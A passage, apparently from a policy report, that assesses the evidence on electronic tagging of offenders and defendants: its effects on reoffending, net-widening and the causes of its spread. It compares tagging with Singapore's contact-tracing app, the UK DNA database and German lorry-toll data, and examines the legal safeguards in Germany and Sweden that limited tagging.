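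Reviews that pool many studies tend to find a much smaller effect on reoffending. The College of Policing's *Electronic monitoring of offenders* (2017), a summary for police in England and Wales, is based mainly on a systematic review of 33 studies. The reviewers could combine 17 of them, and found a fall in reoffending small enough to be due to chance. Four of the 17 showed a statistically significant fall, two a significant rise, and 11 neither.

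That average mixes different treatments. In the three studies where tags replaced prison instead of following it, reoffending fell significantly. It also fell in three studies of sex offenders. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Electronic monitoring for adult offenders* (2018) criticises two other reviews for combining comparisons with prison and comparisons with community supervision, since doing better than one is quite different from doing better than the other. The only study of sex offenders that the ministry considered robust, however, found no reduction in reoffending.

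Officials are more likely to notice an offence by someone they are monitoring, so in all these comparisons a tag can reduce crime and still appear to have no effect. This makes results that favour tagging somewhat more convincing and null results harder to interpret.

### Defendants awaiting trial

The same judge may tag some defendants who would otherwise be in jail and others who would otherwise simply be released. The economist Roman Rivera has tried to separate the two effects in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. In June 2013, when its jail was overcrowded, the county introduced a type of bail that let defendants leave jail without paying if they wore a home tag. Judges soon used it in more than a quarter of cases.

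Rivera found that about half of the tagged defendants would otherwise have been in jail and that judges would have released the other half, according to *Analyzing the Effects of Electronic Pretrial Monitoring*, an interview published by Arnold Ventures, a foundation that funds some of this work.

Rivera (2022), in *Release, Detain, or Surveil?*, drew on 84,332 cases from July 2013 to December 2015 and concentrated on the 51,348 that involved more serious charges. One judge sat each day, on an irregular rota, so a defendant's chance of getting a tag depended partly on the date of the hearing. The judges also differed in how they treated particular charges and histories. Rivera used both kinds of variation to estimate how a tag compared with each alternative, for defendants whose treatment depended on the judge:

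| Outcome | Tag compared with release | Tag compared with jail |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a court date | Down 5.5 percentage points | Up 7 points |
| New case before trial | Up 7.1 points | Up 16 points |
| Sentenced to custody | No clear change | Down 4.9 points |

The comparison with jail is easier to interpret. People in jail have little opportunity to miss court or commit crimes outside, so releasing them on tags was bound to increase both. The extra crime was mostly minor, and Rivera estimates that it cost society less than jail would have. Tagged defendants were also less likely to receive a custodial sentence, possibly because people in jail feel more pressure to plead guilty.

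Tagging did less well when compared with release. It got more people to court, but Rivera notes that text-message reminders can also do that. New cases rose, partly because defendants were charged with breaking the rules of the tag itself. More than half of the tagged defendants who faced such a charge in a new case faced no other charge. Rivera also used a second method to estimate effects for a wider range of defendants, and found that minor crime fell slightly but charges for breaking the rules still rose. Rivera concludes that tags are a reasonable substitute for jail but may not prevent enough serious crime to justify tagging people whom judges would otherwise release.

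A second American study, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Pretrial Special Conditions* (Anderson, Valentine and Holman, 2023), is less favourable still. It matched people released with GPS tags in two large urban areas with similar people released without them. Tags did not significantly improve attendance at court, and police arrested the tagged group more often. That could be because officials were watching them more closely, or because they were riskier to begin with in ways the data did not capture.

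Some people on pretrial tags are jailed without a new offence. The Prison Policy Initiative, a campaign group, reports in *Not an alternative* that 95% of people who failed to complete pretrial tagging in Los Angeles County between 2015 and 2021 went back to jail for technical violations. That is a share of those who failed, not of everyone tagged, so it isn't a breach rate like the 15% in the worked example.

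The financial case also depends on how many of the people tagged would otherwise have been in jail. Tagging in Cook County costs about $15 a day and jail about $150. Tagging 100 people for a day costs $1,500 and, if half of them would have been in jail, appears to save $7,500. But a jail has to pay its guards and heat its buildings even when a few cells are empty. Rivera suggests that the short-run saving from holding one person fewer is closer to $30 a day. At that rate, keeping 50 people out of jail saves $1,500, just enough to cover the tagging. If the county can cut staff or close buildings in the longer run, the saving rises to about $90 per person a day, and the county gains.

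### How a scheme can cut crime and still widen the net

A study of reoffending measures how people behave once they are tagged, but it doesn't show what the authorities would otherwise have done with them. If a judge tags someone who would otherwise have been released, the tag extends the justice system's control instead of replacing prison, even if it also stops that person from committing a burglary.

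Suppose that the 600 people in the worked example who were not bound for prison would otherwise have received ordinary community orders, and that tags work as well for them as Brunton-Smith's first study suggests. Tagging them would then cut the number who reoffend within a year by 66, from 306 (51%) to 240 (40%). But all 600 would live under a curfew, and 90 would go to prison for breaches. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this is worthwhile, and their judgment would depend partly on how serious the prevented crimes were.

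Net-widening can also make a scheme look better than it is. If officials tag people who were already unlikely to offend, few will reoffend, and anyone who simply compares them with released prisoners will credit the tag. Bonta and colleagues call this the "cream puff" factor. It helps explain why so many early programmes reported that 80% or 90% of participants finished successfully.

A tagging scheme that keeps people out of prison can be worthwhile even if it does not reduce reoffending, as long as it does not increase it, because people keep more of their freedom and the state may spend less.

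### Which schemes replaced prison?

A few places have figures that show, at least roughly, how many tags took the place of a cell:

| Place | Increase in tagging | Fall in custody | Share of tags that replaced custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, after 1997 | From a few hundred to nearly 4,000 a year | About 4,000 a year | Most |
| Cook County, after 2013 | More than a quarter of bail decisions | Rivera's estimate | About half |
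| New Zealand, after 2007 | 3,500 new home detention sentences a year | 750 prison sentences a year | About a fifth |

The figures for Sweden and New Zealand compare totals before and after a change in the law, so other trends in crime or sentencing could have distorted them, but the difference between the two countries is still very large. New Zealand's law described home detention as an alternative to prison, yet prison sentences fell by only about one for every five new sentences of home detention. At that ratio, if breaches had led courts to imprison more than about 21% of the people given those new sentences, more people would have gone to prison than before.

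In Sweden, a court first imposed a prison sentence, and a separate agency then decided whether the person could serve it at home on a tag. Courts could still have started giving short prison sentences to people they would once have fined, knowing that those people would probably stay at home. Grenet and colleagues found no sign that judges changed the length of prison sentences to account for the scheme, but that check would not detect people who would previously have avoided prison altogether. However, the combined number of people in prison and on tags hardly rose, which suggests there were few such people.

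The two-step procedure in New South Wales had the same aim, although the judge made both decisions. Williams and Weatherburn compared tagging only with prison, so they could not tell whether some judges chose custody more readily because a tag was available.

Judges in Cook County had no such restriction. They could choose release, a tag or jail at a single hearing, and the tag was attractive in doubtful cases because the sheriff, who ran the programme, would bear responsibility if something went wrong. Rivera's *Supplemental Appendix* (2025) compares the court's decisions before and after tags arrived to estimate how many tagged defendants would otherwise have been released and how many would have been jailed. If, for illustration, judges had released 40 in every 100 defendants before tags arrived and 30 afterwards, with no change in the kinds of cases, then ten of those now on tags would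 previously have been released without one.

The pattern was similar in San Francisco after a California court ruled in 2018 that judges must consider what defendants can afford and use the least restrictive conditions that will work. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Smith and Robson, 2022) reports that detention fell from 25% of cases to 22%, and release on cash bail from 22% to 14%. Release to tagging or intensive case management doubled from 14% to 28%. The fall in detention was only about a fifth of that increase. Much of the rest probably came from people who would previously have paid for their release and were now supervised more closely instead. Tagged defendants also spent an average of seven days in jail before release, so many of them experienced both jail and tagging.

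Tagging in England and Wales has replaced prison in some schemes and added control in others. Home detention curfew replaces the last part of a prison term, because people stay in prison until they are tagged. The tagged curfews that Brunton-Smith studied added control to sentences that people were already serving in the community, although judges may occasionally impose one instead of prison. The GPS scheme for burglars and thieves also added control, because they were leaving prison anyway. The Sentencing Act 2026 replaces some time in prison through early release and adds control through its change to bail.

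Tags therefore replaced prison most reliably where the authorities had already decided on a prison sentence. Where officials could also tag people they would otherwise have released, tags added to control. Replacing prison also requires someone to accept the risk of letting a prisoner live at home, and officials can become unwilling to accept it. In late 2007 a new agency took over assessments for the New South Wales scheme and presumed everyone unsuitable until they proved otherwise. Judges lost faith in the scheme, and it almost disappeared.

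## What pushes a monitoring tool beyond its first use?

Tags tend to add to control where officials can put them on people they would otherwise have released. This doesn't explain why officials do so, or why the data has gained new uses and the records have become more detailed. There are six plausible causes: tags are cheap, prisons are full, firms earn money from each device, officials fear blame, the people monitored can't realistically refuse, and governments often don't publish how many people they monitor. Some of these causes fit the history much better than others, and none explains growth in scope, population and intensity equally well.

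### The low cost of adding a person

Monitoring one person in England and Wales costs an average of £4,900 a year, according to the National Audit Office. That includes probation's costs but not those of the police or courts. A prison place costs £59,000, about 12 times as much, according to HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Annual Report 2025-26*. The running cost of a place also rose by around 5% a year between 2014/15 and 2023/24, according to a written answer to Parliament, *Prisons* (Richards, 2026).

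At those prices, tagging 12 people for a year costs about as much as imprisoning one. The scheme would break even if one of the 12 would otherwise have been in prison and courts would have sent the other 11 home without a tag. A low price therefore makes net-widening affordable. But average costs exaggerate the saving from keeping one person out of prison. If the true saving were a fifth of the average cost, as Rivera suggests it is for Cook County's jail in the short run, the scheme would break even only if at least five of the 12 would otherwise have been in prison.

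Tagging someone costs far less than locking them up, but it adds to the cost of ordinary supervision. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank that believes tags are underused, estimates that the equipment costs about $1,800 per person a year. A prison or jail cell costs about $30,000 and ordinary probation about $1,000, so adding a tag nearly triples the cost of probation. If price alone had driven the growth of tagging, agencies would have had little reason to tag people on probation. Many agencies avoid the extra expense by charging the wearer. *Electronic Monitoring Is Not the Answer* (Kilgore, 2015) cites a survey that found such fees in every state except Hawaii.

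The device is only part of the cost. American contractors charged between $3 and $15 a day for a tag when Kilgore was writing, but experts put the real cost at about $25 with administration included. Much of the extra work comes from alerts. The Niskanen Center describes an Indiana programme in which 325 people generated 1,100 alerts in a month, ten of which led to enforcement. Kilgore notes that tagging had grown more slowly than its supporters predicted, so a low price was not enough by itself to make it spread.

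Low cost best explains growth in population. It also helps explain growth in scope, because an agency that already holds location data can use software to search it for a new purpose at little extra cost. The English scheme that compares wearers' movements with reported crimes ran more than a million such searches. Low cost explains growth in intensity poorly, since ICE moved people from its app to a tag that cost almost three times as much.

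### Prison crowding

Crowding prompted some expansions. Judge Love was looking for a way to relieve full jails, and the British government doubled the maximum period of home detention curfew because prisons were short of space. The Ministry of Justice's *Annual Statement on Prison Capacity* warns that if prisons ran out of places, courts would have to suspend trials and police would have to stop making arrests. It says building more prisons will not be enough, and presents the Sentencing Act 2026 as part of the answer. The Act should reduce demand by around 7,500 prison places, according to an official estimate cited in the Prison Reform Trust's *The state of our prisons*.

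Overcrowding explains the timing less well over the longer run. The Prison Reform Trust reports that prisons in England and Wales have been overcrowded every year since 1994, and that the level has hardly changed in 20 years. A constant condition can't explain why tagging grew when it did. Overcrowding eased slightly in 2021 and 2022 because the pandemic had closed courts, yet ministers promised in September 2021 to nearly double the number of people on tags. An acute shortage of prison places, like the one in 2024, explains the longer home detention curfews much better than it explains that earlier target.

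Conditions in 2026 offer another test of whether crowding drives the expansion of tagging. In July the chief inspector of prisons, Charlie Taylor, wrote that the prison service had some much-needed space for the first time in years, though the Ministry of Justice's *Prisons data* shows that 23.9% of prisoners were still in crowded accommodation in 2025-26. Even so, the government is still expanding tagging, and the Sentencing Act has made it the default for many prison leavers whether or not there are empty cells. Tagging may have helped create the space, so its continued use doesn't prove that crowding was unimportant. But if the space lasts and the number of tags never falls, crowding will look more like what prompted the expansion than its continuing cause.

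Prison crowding explains the growth of tagging only among people who would otherwise be in prison. It does not explain why courts added tagged curfews to community sentences, or why the ministry put GPS tags on burglars who were leaving prison anyway. It also does not explain why police gained new uses for the data, since searching location records does not reduce crowding.

### Firms paid for each device

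Most American agencies lease their equipment at a daily rate, according to the Niskanen Center, so a supplier earns more when an agency tags more people or keeps them on tags for longer. GEO Group also earns more when ICE replaces the app with a tag. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that firms drive the spread, but in much of the history officials appear to have moved first.

Judge Love had to seek out a supplier, and several companies turned him down. In England and Wales, ministers set their target two years before they awarded Serco its contract. Growth brings Serco extra work and risk as well as revenue. The company had planned to cut costs by sending one officer instead of two on more visits, which would have almost halved its field workforce, but delays kept it from doing so on schedule. By June 2026 the Ministry of Justice had agreed to pay Serco up to £48 million extra over the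 contract's life, including up to £6 million to keep staff for the surge expected from the Sentencing Act.

Kilgore, a critic of the tagging industry, notes that its biggest owners also made money from imprisonment. GEO ran prisons, and Securus, which owned another large tagging company, sold phone calls to prisoners. He argues that they therefore had little reason to campaign for tags as a replacement for prison, and instead concentrated on buying rivals and outbidding them for existing contracts. If he is right, firms did little to bring about the replacement of prison that reformers wanted, but their income from prisons gave them no reason to resist tagging people who would not have been in prison.

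Payment per device is most convincing as an explanation for more intense monitoring, where a contractor earns more from closer monitoring. It may also help keep the number of tagged people high once it has grown. It explains little about the scope of monitoring, because a firm that leases a tag by the day earns the same fee whether or not police search the data.

### Who takes the blame

An official who wants to avoid trouble will tag people in doubtful cases. If the official releases someone without a tag and that person commits a murder, the official may face an inquiry and hostile headlines. If the official tags 100 people who would have behaved well anyway, there will probably be no inquiry, because nobody can prove that any particular tag was unnecessary.

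Yet murders by people on tags have sometimes made officials more reluctant to use tags, according to the Niskanen Center and Kilgore. In 2013 a man on parole in Colorado removed his tag and killed two people within five days, one of them the head of the state's prisons. The center says his supervisors did not respond to the tag's alert until a few hours before he killed his second victim. Such killings were rare. The center counts at least 25 homicides by monitored people in the US between 1989 and 2009.

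The two reactions are consistent because the risk of blame depends on what the official would do without a tag. A tag protects an official who would otherwise release the person, but it exposes one who would otherwise choose prison, because someone in a cell cannot commit a murder in the community. Officials who fear blame are therefore more likely to tag people who would have gone home than people who would have been locked up, which tends to cause net-widening. This explanation fits the early American programmes that rejected most of the candidates referred to them, and the New South Wales scheme that almost disappeared after a more cautious agency took over its assessments.

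Of the six causes, fear of blame best explains why tags so often increased control instead of replacing prison. The evidence is indirect, however, because officials' motives are inferred from their decisions. Local practice also varies too much for fear of blame to be the only cause. New York City's judges presumably dislike bad headlines as much as judges in Los Angeles do, but New York's pretrial programme monitored only five people in two years.

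Fear of blame can also lead officials to choose more intensive monitoring, since a GPS trail lets them claim they watched someone more closely than a home tag would allow. But a detailed record also gives officials more to be blamed for. In Tennessee, a sample of 68 people with GPS tags produced 11,347 alerts in ten months, and officers left 80% of them unresolved. If one of those people had gone on to kill someone, investigators would have found a list of unresolved alerts.

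### Consent under threat, and missing counts

Kilgore, who wore a tag on parole, accepts that for most people a monitor is better than a cell. Someone facing detention will therefore agree to almost any conditions that come with a monitor. In Washington, D.C., those conditions include letting the pretrial agency share tracking data with the police. This helps explain how American agencies expanded both the scope of monitoring, by putting the data to new uses, and its intensity, by imposing dozens of rules on each wearer. Agreement also makes a condition harder to challenge later, because the agency can show that the wearer signed it.

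But authorities have often expanded tagging without asking for consent. A 2021 order made the English crime-matching scheme compulsory for people who met its criteria, and in the 2025 memo ICE told officers to tag people who had complied with the app for years. Consent under threat makes expansion easier for an agency that already wants it, but doesn't explain why the agency wants it.

A lack of public counts can also help tagging grow, but it isn't necessary. The US government doesn't regularly count the people on tags, and voters can hardly object to growth they don't know about. But tagging also grew in England and Wales, which publish regular figures and where ministers announced the growth in advance as an achievement.

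The published English figures show how many people wear each kind of tag, but they omit much that would matter to a critic, such as how many breaches lead to enforcement and how often police search the wearers' data. Missing information is therefore more likely to let new uses of tagging spread unnoticed than to explain a rise in the number of people tagged.

### Is tagging typical?

All this evidence comes from a tool that spread, so it can show how spread happens but not how often. To find the rate, a researcher would have to list every monitoring tool that governments introduced in a given period and follow each one, including those forgotten because they stayed within their original limits or were shut down.

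The three cases below do not supply that rate either, since all of them became public controversies and people still discuss two of them because of a legal limit. They help to show which causes matter because they turned out differently from tagging and from one another.

#### Singapore's contact-tracing app

Singapore launched TraceTogether in 2020 to find people who had been close to someone with COVID-19. Phones and small tokens used Bluetooth to record which other users were nearby. In a speech, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, the minister in charge explained that the system did not collect locations, stored the records in encrypted form on the user's own device, and deleted them after 25 days (Balakrishnan, 2021).

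Use of the app grew slowly at first. It reached almost 80% of residents after the government gave assurances about privacy and made the system compulsory for entering some public places, such as malls, according to Inquirer News' *Singapore admits police can access contact-tracing data* (2021). One assurance was that the data would be used only to contain the virus.

The assurance was wrong. In January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether police could use the data. Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, answered that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) already let them obtain any data for a criminal investigation. Police had used that power in a murder case in May 2020. Balakrishnan told parliament the next day, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier."

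None of the six causes explains this very well. No firm stood to gain, and no minister had decided to widen the app's purpose. A general police power covered the new records as soon as they existed. Collecting less data did not prevent it, even though the records were of doubtful use to detectives. A Singaporean lawyer quoted in *Countries vowed to restrict use of COVID-19 data* (Tarabay, 2021) described them as circumstantial evidence at best.

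The government admitted its error, and in February 2021 it passed a law that allowed police access but limited it. According to the *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, officials could use identifiable data only for contact tracing or to investigate seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. The limits overrode every other law. Anyone who misused the data could face two years in prison or a fine of S$20,000, four times the previous maximum. The South China Morning Post reported that the government would have to go back to parliament to add categories.

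The share of residents with the app or a token rose from 78% to more than 80% in the first month, according to the ministry, with no sign of the drop in participation that critics had warned about. But people needed the app or a token to enter some buildings, and the figures don't measure how many kept it switched on elsewhere.

The law also required the government to stop collecting data and delete what it held once the pandemic no longer justified the system. The government stopped collecting data, and by 1 February 2024 it had deleted all the identifiable data except the records from the 2020 murder case, which police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction, according to the ministry's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). Officials also dismantled the computer systems behind the app.

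Because detailed TraceTogether data was deleted, nobody can now establish exactly what the roughly S$180 million programme achieved. In May 2026 an opposition politician asked how many infections the app had found that ordinary contact tracing would have missed. Singapore's Ministry of Health replied in *Assessing TraceTogether's Contribution to COVID-19 Contact Tracing* (2026) that it no longer had detailed data.

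#### The UK's DNA database

The UK set up its National DNA Database in 1995 to match traces from crime scenes with people who had been charged or convicted. Police had to destroy the sample of anyone who was acquitted. Parliament removed this duty in 2001, and from 2004 it let police take DNA on arrest. The database's main purpose hardly changed, but it quickly came to cover many more people. By March 2007 it held records on about 3.8 million people, and police had added 722,000 samples in a year, according to ITPro's *UK DNA database biggest in world*.

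Two people from Sheffield challenged the policy. Police arrested one, known as S, at age 11 for attempted robbery, and a court acquitted him. Prosecutors dropped a harassment case against the other, Michael Marper. Police refused to destroy either person's DNA. In December 2008, in *S and Marper v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights held that keeping unconvicted people's DNA indefinitely, whatever their age or the alleged offence, violated their right to private life.

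Parliament responded with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which took effect in late 2013, nearly five years after the judgment. Police deleted more than 1.7 million profiles. They may still take DNA from everyone they arrest for a recordable offence, but they must now destroy the physical sample within six months in most cases and keep only the profile, a short series of numbers. Depending on the case, they may keep the profile indefinitely or for three to five years, or must destroy it immediately. According to *Supplementary content* from the FIND Strategy Board, which oversees the database, the law also lists the purposes for which police may use it "and no other". These include solving crimes, national security and identifying the dead.

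The database is nevertheless bigger than it was before the judgment. It held 7.2 million profiles of individuals in the year to March 2024, according to the FIND Strategy Board's *Forensic Information Databases annual report 2023 to 2024*. About 17% were duplicates, so they represented roughly 6 million people. Police deleted 146,080 profiles that year, but profiles of convicted adults accumulate because the rules let police keep most of them indefinitely. The court limited who could stay on the database but didn't limit its size. The Home Office has published its *National DNA Database statistics* in most quarters since 2013, and that hasn't stopped the growth either.

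Each profile can now also help police find the person's relatives. If a trace from a crime scene matches nobody on the database, police can search for partial matches that might belong to a parent, child or sibling of the culprit. This can lead them to people who have never been arrested and have no record there.

The limits also need someone to apply them. An independent commissioner decides whether police may keep the DNA of people arrested for certain serious offences but never charged. The last Conservative government planned to abolish the post, but its bill lapsed when it called the 2024 election, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes Annual Report for England and Wales*. The post was vacant from August 2024 until the appointment of William Webster, reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Stirling University professor named Biometrics and Surveillance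 Camera Commissioner*. An interim commissioner covered the DNA work from July 2025.

#### Germany's lorry tolls

Germany began charging heavy lorries for using its motorways in 2005. Units in the cab use satellite positioning to work out the distance driven, and cameras on gantries photograph vehicles to catch drivers who have not paid. The system's data could show police which lorries had passed a given point and when.

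The toll statute allows officials to use the data only for the toll, and it expressly forbids anyone to hand over, use or seize the data under any other law. That ban prevents the kind of access under another law that surprised Singapore's minister. Interior ministers and senior police officers have since asked for access in serious cases, without success.

The hardest test of the ban came when a driver spent several years shooting at other vehicles on the motorways. Federal police could not search the toll records, so they set up their own number-plate readers along the routes, which recorded other motorists too. They compared the results with the times and places of the shootings and arrested a lorry driver in 2013. Police could still monitor the roads under the ban, but they had to build a separate system for a particular investigation.

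The ban was still in place when Germany extended the toll to lighter lorries in 2024. The one added use of toll data is an index of lorry traffic, which the Federal Statistical Office publishes as an early sign of how the economy is doing. The index does not identify any driver or vehicle. Singapore's law made a similar exception for anonymised research.

Several features of Germany's system might have encouraged its spread to other uses. The data already existed and would have been easy to search, drivers could not avoid the toll on the motorways, and a minister who refused to help catch a gunman risked public anger. The main difference from Singapore was that Germany's legislature had dealt with the police's general powers at the start, before a murder case made restrictions look unreasonable.

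### When to expect spread

Together the four systems suggest conditions that someone could check in a fifth. They are hypotheses, since the cases that suggested them cannot also confirm them, and they differ for each direction:

| Direction | Spread is likely when | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The operator keeps records that identify people, another body has a use for them, and that body's existing powers reach them | How long the operator keeps the records, who can demand them, and whether a specific law overrides those demands |
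| Population | Officials can add people they would otherwise leave alone, someone else bears much of the cost, and the public would blame the officials for leaving out the wrong person | Who decides, who pays, and what would have happened to each person without the tool |
| Intensity | The equipment can already record more, or the supplier earns more from a closer watch, and the people monitored cannot refuse | Who can change the settings, whether they need new approval, and what someone loses by saying no |

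The conditions in each row matter most in combination. Toll data identified vehicles and would have helped the police, but the law barred them from using it, and the scope of its use hardly changed. If officials can monitor only people whom a court has already sentenced to prison, as in Sweden's scheme, a low price should reduce the prison population more than it increases the number of people under state control. A GPS tag set to alert staff only when the wearer enters a forbidden zone still stores all the wearer's movements, so a rule change could immediately increase the intensity of monitoring.

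An end date works against spread in all three directions. TraceTogether was required to end once its original purpose had gone, and it is the only one of the four systems that no longer exists. Such a requirement is easier to write for a pandemic than for crime or unpaid tolls, which have no end. For a permanent problem, the nearest equivalent is a system that lapses after a fixed term unless the legislature votes to renew it.

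## Which safeguards slowed the spread of tagging?

A safeguard slowed the spread of tagging if use stayed low where it applied, fell after its introduction, or rose once a government removed it. Some good rules fail this test. A clear privacy notice, for example, helps the person who reads it but may not change the number of tags. A low number doesn't prove much by itself, because a country may have few tags for reasons unrelated to its rules. A ban on tagging people who have finished their sentences could also work well without visibly changing a national total made up mostly of defendants and prison leavers.

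Governments did not introduce these safeguards at random, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence on reoffending from courts that assigned cases to judges at random.

### Narrow eligibility in Germany

On 30 June 2026 Germany was monitoring 147 people, according to Knauth (2026), in *Kriminalstatistik*. The total for England and Wales that month was 27,847. The rates below assume populations of about 83.5 million and 62 million:

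| | People | Per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 147 | 0.18 |
| England and Wales, everyone monitored | 27,847 | 45 |
| England and Wales, without those on radio-frequency tags | 19,606 | 32 |

The German figure covers only GPS tags, so the last row is the fairer comparison. That row still includes alcohol tags and the Home Office's fingerprint scanners. On that basis, the rate in England and Wales is about 180 times Germany's.

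German federal law has allowed GPS tagging since January 2011. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled in December 2009 that Germany could not keep some offenders in preventive detention beyond the limit that applied when courts sentenced them. Germany therefore had to release people whom officials still considered dangerous, and parliament introduced tagging for them.

A court can order this tag only as part of the supervision that follows release. The person must normally have served in full a sentence of at least three years, or have left a secure hospital or preventive detention. The offence must be on a list of serious crimes, mainly violent and sexual ones. The person must also be at risk of committing another such crime, and the tag must appear necessary to prevent it, according to Hesse's justice ministry (Hessisches Justizministerium, 2021). *Die elektronische Aufenthaltsüberwachung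 im Rahmen der Führungsaufsicht* (Kinzig and Bräuchle, 2016) describes the typical wearer as a man who served all eight years of a sentence for sexual coercion and assault, and whose treatment in prison had little success.

Legislatures have since added other groups. State police laws allow tagging to prevent crimes, without a conviction, and immigration law allows it for foreigners who have been told to leave the country. Few people wear a tag on either basis:

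| Legal basis | 31 January 2026 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision after release | 121 | 128 |
| State police laws | 27 | 18 |
| Immigration law | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 150 | 147 |

The January figures come from the Hessisches Justizministerium's *Aktive Elektronische Aufenthaltsüberwachungen (EAÜ) zum 31. Januar 2026* (2026). It gives 28 for the police laws, but its state figures add up to 27, which fits the overall total. The law on the federal criminal police also permits tagging, but nobody was tagged under it in January.

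Use in Germany has therefore stayed low. In the mid-2010s just over 100 people there were on tags, compared with about 12,000 in England and Wales. The law mainly slowed the spread of tagging to new groups of people. Nearly half of the people on tags in England and Wales in March 2026 were on court bail or serving a community sentence, and Germany hardly tags either group. The main exception is Hesse, which since 2000 has used a home tag for people who might otherwise go to prison. The figure of 147 does not include people on the Hesse tag.

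Released offenders challenged the federal law, but the Federal Constitutional Court upheld it in a decision published in February 2021. In its press release, *Unsuccessful constitutional complaint challenging electronic monitoring of persons released from prison* (2021), the court called tagging a "very intrusive interference with fundamental rights". German constitutional law forbids total surveillance, but the judges found that tagging did not amount to that. The system records locations automatically, and staff may look at them only for specific reasons.

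The court's approval was provisional. Ten years after tagging began, there were still no long-term studies of whether it prevented crime, and the court told the legislature to evaluate it (Meuer 2021, *Auf Schritt und Tritt*). Meuer welcomes that duty but criticises the court for not requiring an expert to assess how dangerous someone is before a judge orders a tag. The decision left the law's limits on eligibility unchanged, so it can't explain why the number of people tagged was already low.

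### Germany's extension to domestic violence

Parliament has widened eligibility. An Act of 2 July 2026 will let courts tag people to enforce protection orders in cases of domestic violence and stalking. It also covers parents who endanger their children and are under a court order restricting contact with them. The wearer does not need to have a criminal conviction.

The *Gesetz zur Einführung der elektronischen Aufenthaltsüberwachung und der Täterarbeit im Gewaltschutzgesetz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) allows tagging only if a judge finds it indispensable because specific facts suggest that the person will break the protection order and put the victim's life, body, freedom or sexual self-determination in concrete danger. A tagging order lasts at most six months. The court can extend it by up to three months at a time if the conditions still hold, and must end it as soon as it learns that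 they don't.

The Act also limits scope and intensity by restricting the data:

- Staff may normally use the location data only after the system reports that the wearer has crossed a boundary, come too close to the victim or interfered with the device. They may also use it without such a report if that is indispensable to avert a serious and immediate danger to someone.
- They must delete data within two months unless they need it for one of the listed purposes.
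- Inside the wearer's home, the system should record only that he is there, as far as the technology allows.
- Prosecutors can use the data for breaches of the order and related offences against the victim. They cannot check it against unrelated burglaries, as officials in England and Wales do.

These limits are untested, because the tagging rules do not take effect until 1 July 2027. *Hessisches Justizministerium rechnet mit 400 spanischen Fußfesseln* (2026) gives the Hessian ministry's forecast of 400 domestic violence tags nationwide. If 400 more people wore tags at the same time, the German total would nearly quadruple but stay under 0.7 per 100,000 residents.

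The case for the Act relied partly on earlier uses of tagging. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 21/5809*, a committee report from the German parliament, says that when parliament created protection orders in 2001, it thought the threat of criminal punishment was enough to enforce them, but that tagging has since become established in other areas of law. The tag that parliament created for a small group of released offenders thus became a precedent for tagging people with no conviction. Statutory limits can keep the number of people tagged small for 15 years, but a later parliament can change them.

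In some states, existing law requires police to end a tagging order once a court issues a protection order, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 21/4082*. A victim who obtains a protection order could therefore lose the protection of the tag.

Officials had already begun using tags for domestic violence under these older powers. According to taz's *Gewaltschutz mit GPS-Sender* (2026), in 79 cases since early 2025 they have given the woman a device that warns her if her abuser approaches, and none of these women has been attacked. That is encouraging, but nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the devices. The device also records data about the woman. Under the new Act, a court can provide one only if the victim agrees, and her data is subject to the same limits as the tag wearer's.

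### Prison first, then the tag

In Sweden, a court must impose a prison sentence before the offender can apply to the prison and probation service for a tag. This limits whom officials can tag, because someone who was fined or put on probation has no prison sentence to convert.

Sweden tried this in a few areas from 1994, extended it nationwide in 1997 and made it permanent in 1999. The number of people on these tags later fell. About 3,000 people served all or part of a sentence at home in 2012, compared with nearly 4,000 a year after the 1997 reform, although the two figures may not count exactly the same people. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Old and new uses of electronic monitoring in Sweden* suggests that the number fell because courts were imposing fewer short prison sentences and more community service.

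This decline is good evidence that the rule works. If a tag can only replace a prison sentence, fewer eligible prison sentences should mean fewer tags. Tagged curfews in England and Wales have no such link, because courts can add them to community sentences.

The rule still holds, but it now covers longer sentences. Since January 2026, people with sentences of up to 18 months have been able to apply, up from six months before, according to the Riksdag's *More people to be able to serve prison sentences with electronic monitoring*. Officials must assess applicants more thoroughly if their sentence is over six months. The same law created supervised housing, run by the prison and probation service, where people can serve their sentences on a tag.

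An amendment passed in August 2026 confirms the principle by excluding conditional prison sentences from the law on serving prison sentences with a tag (Svensk författningssamling, *Lag om ändring i lagen (2025:1053) om verkställighet av fängelsestraff*, 2026). Without this exclusion, officials could use the law to tag people whom the court had not sent to prison.

The higher limit increases the risk that judges will impose prison more readily because a tag is available. The study of the 1997 reform is only limited reassurance, because that reform covered terms of three months or less.

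The rule doesn't limit how restrictive tagging can be. People on these tags must stay at home except at set times for purposes such as work, education, medical care and shopping. They must also avoid alcohol and drugs and give samples for testing. The rule also doesn't stop the government from creating separate kinds of tagging. In May 2026 Sweden was planning to tag children at risk of recruitment by gangs, which the minister presented as a way to protect them, according to Brussels Signal's *Sweden plans electronic bracelets to monitor children at risk of gang recruitment* (2026). Some of these children may have committed no crime, so their tags would not replace a prison sentence.

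Until March 2026, courts in England and Wales could tag defendants only as an alternative to custody, which was a weaker version of the Swedish rule. But the same judge could decide at one hearing both that a defendant would otherwise be held in custody and to tag them instead. Defendants had become the largest tagged group by June 2024, so the rule had not kept numbers low.

The old rule may still have kept the number of tagged defendants lower than it would otherwise have been, and its removal makes it possible to check. If that number climbs well above the 9,674 recorded in March 2026, while the number in custody awaiting trial does not fall, the rule was probably preventing some net-widening. It is too soon to judge, partly because officials cleaned up the database just after the change.

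### Court review in the United States

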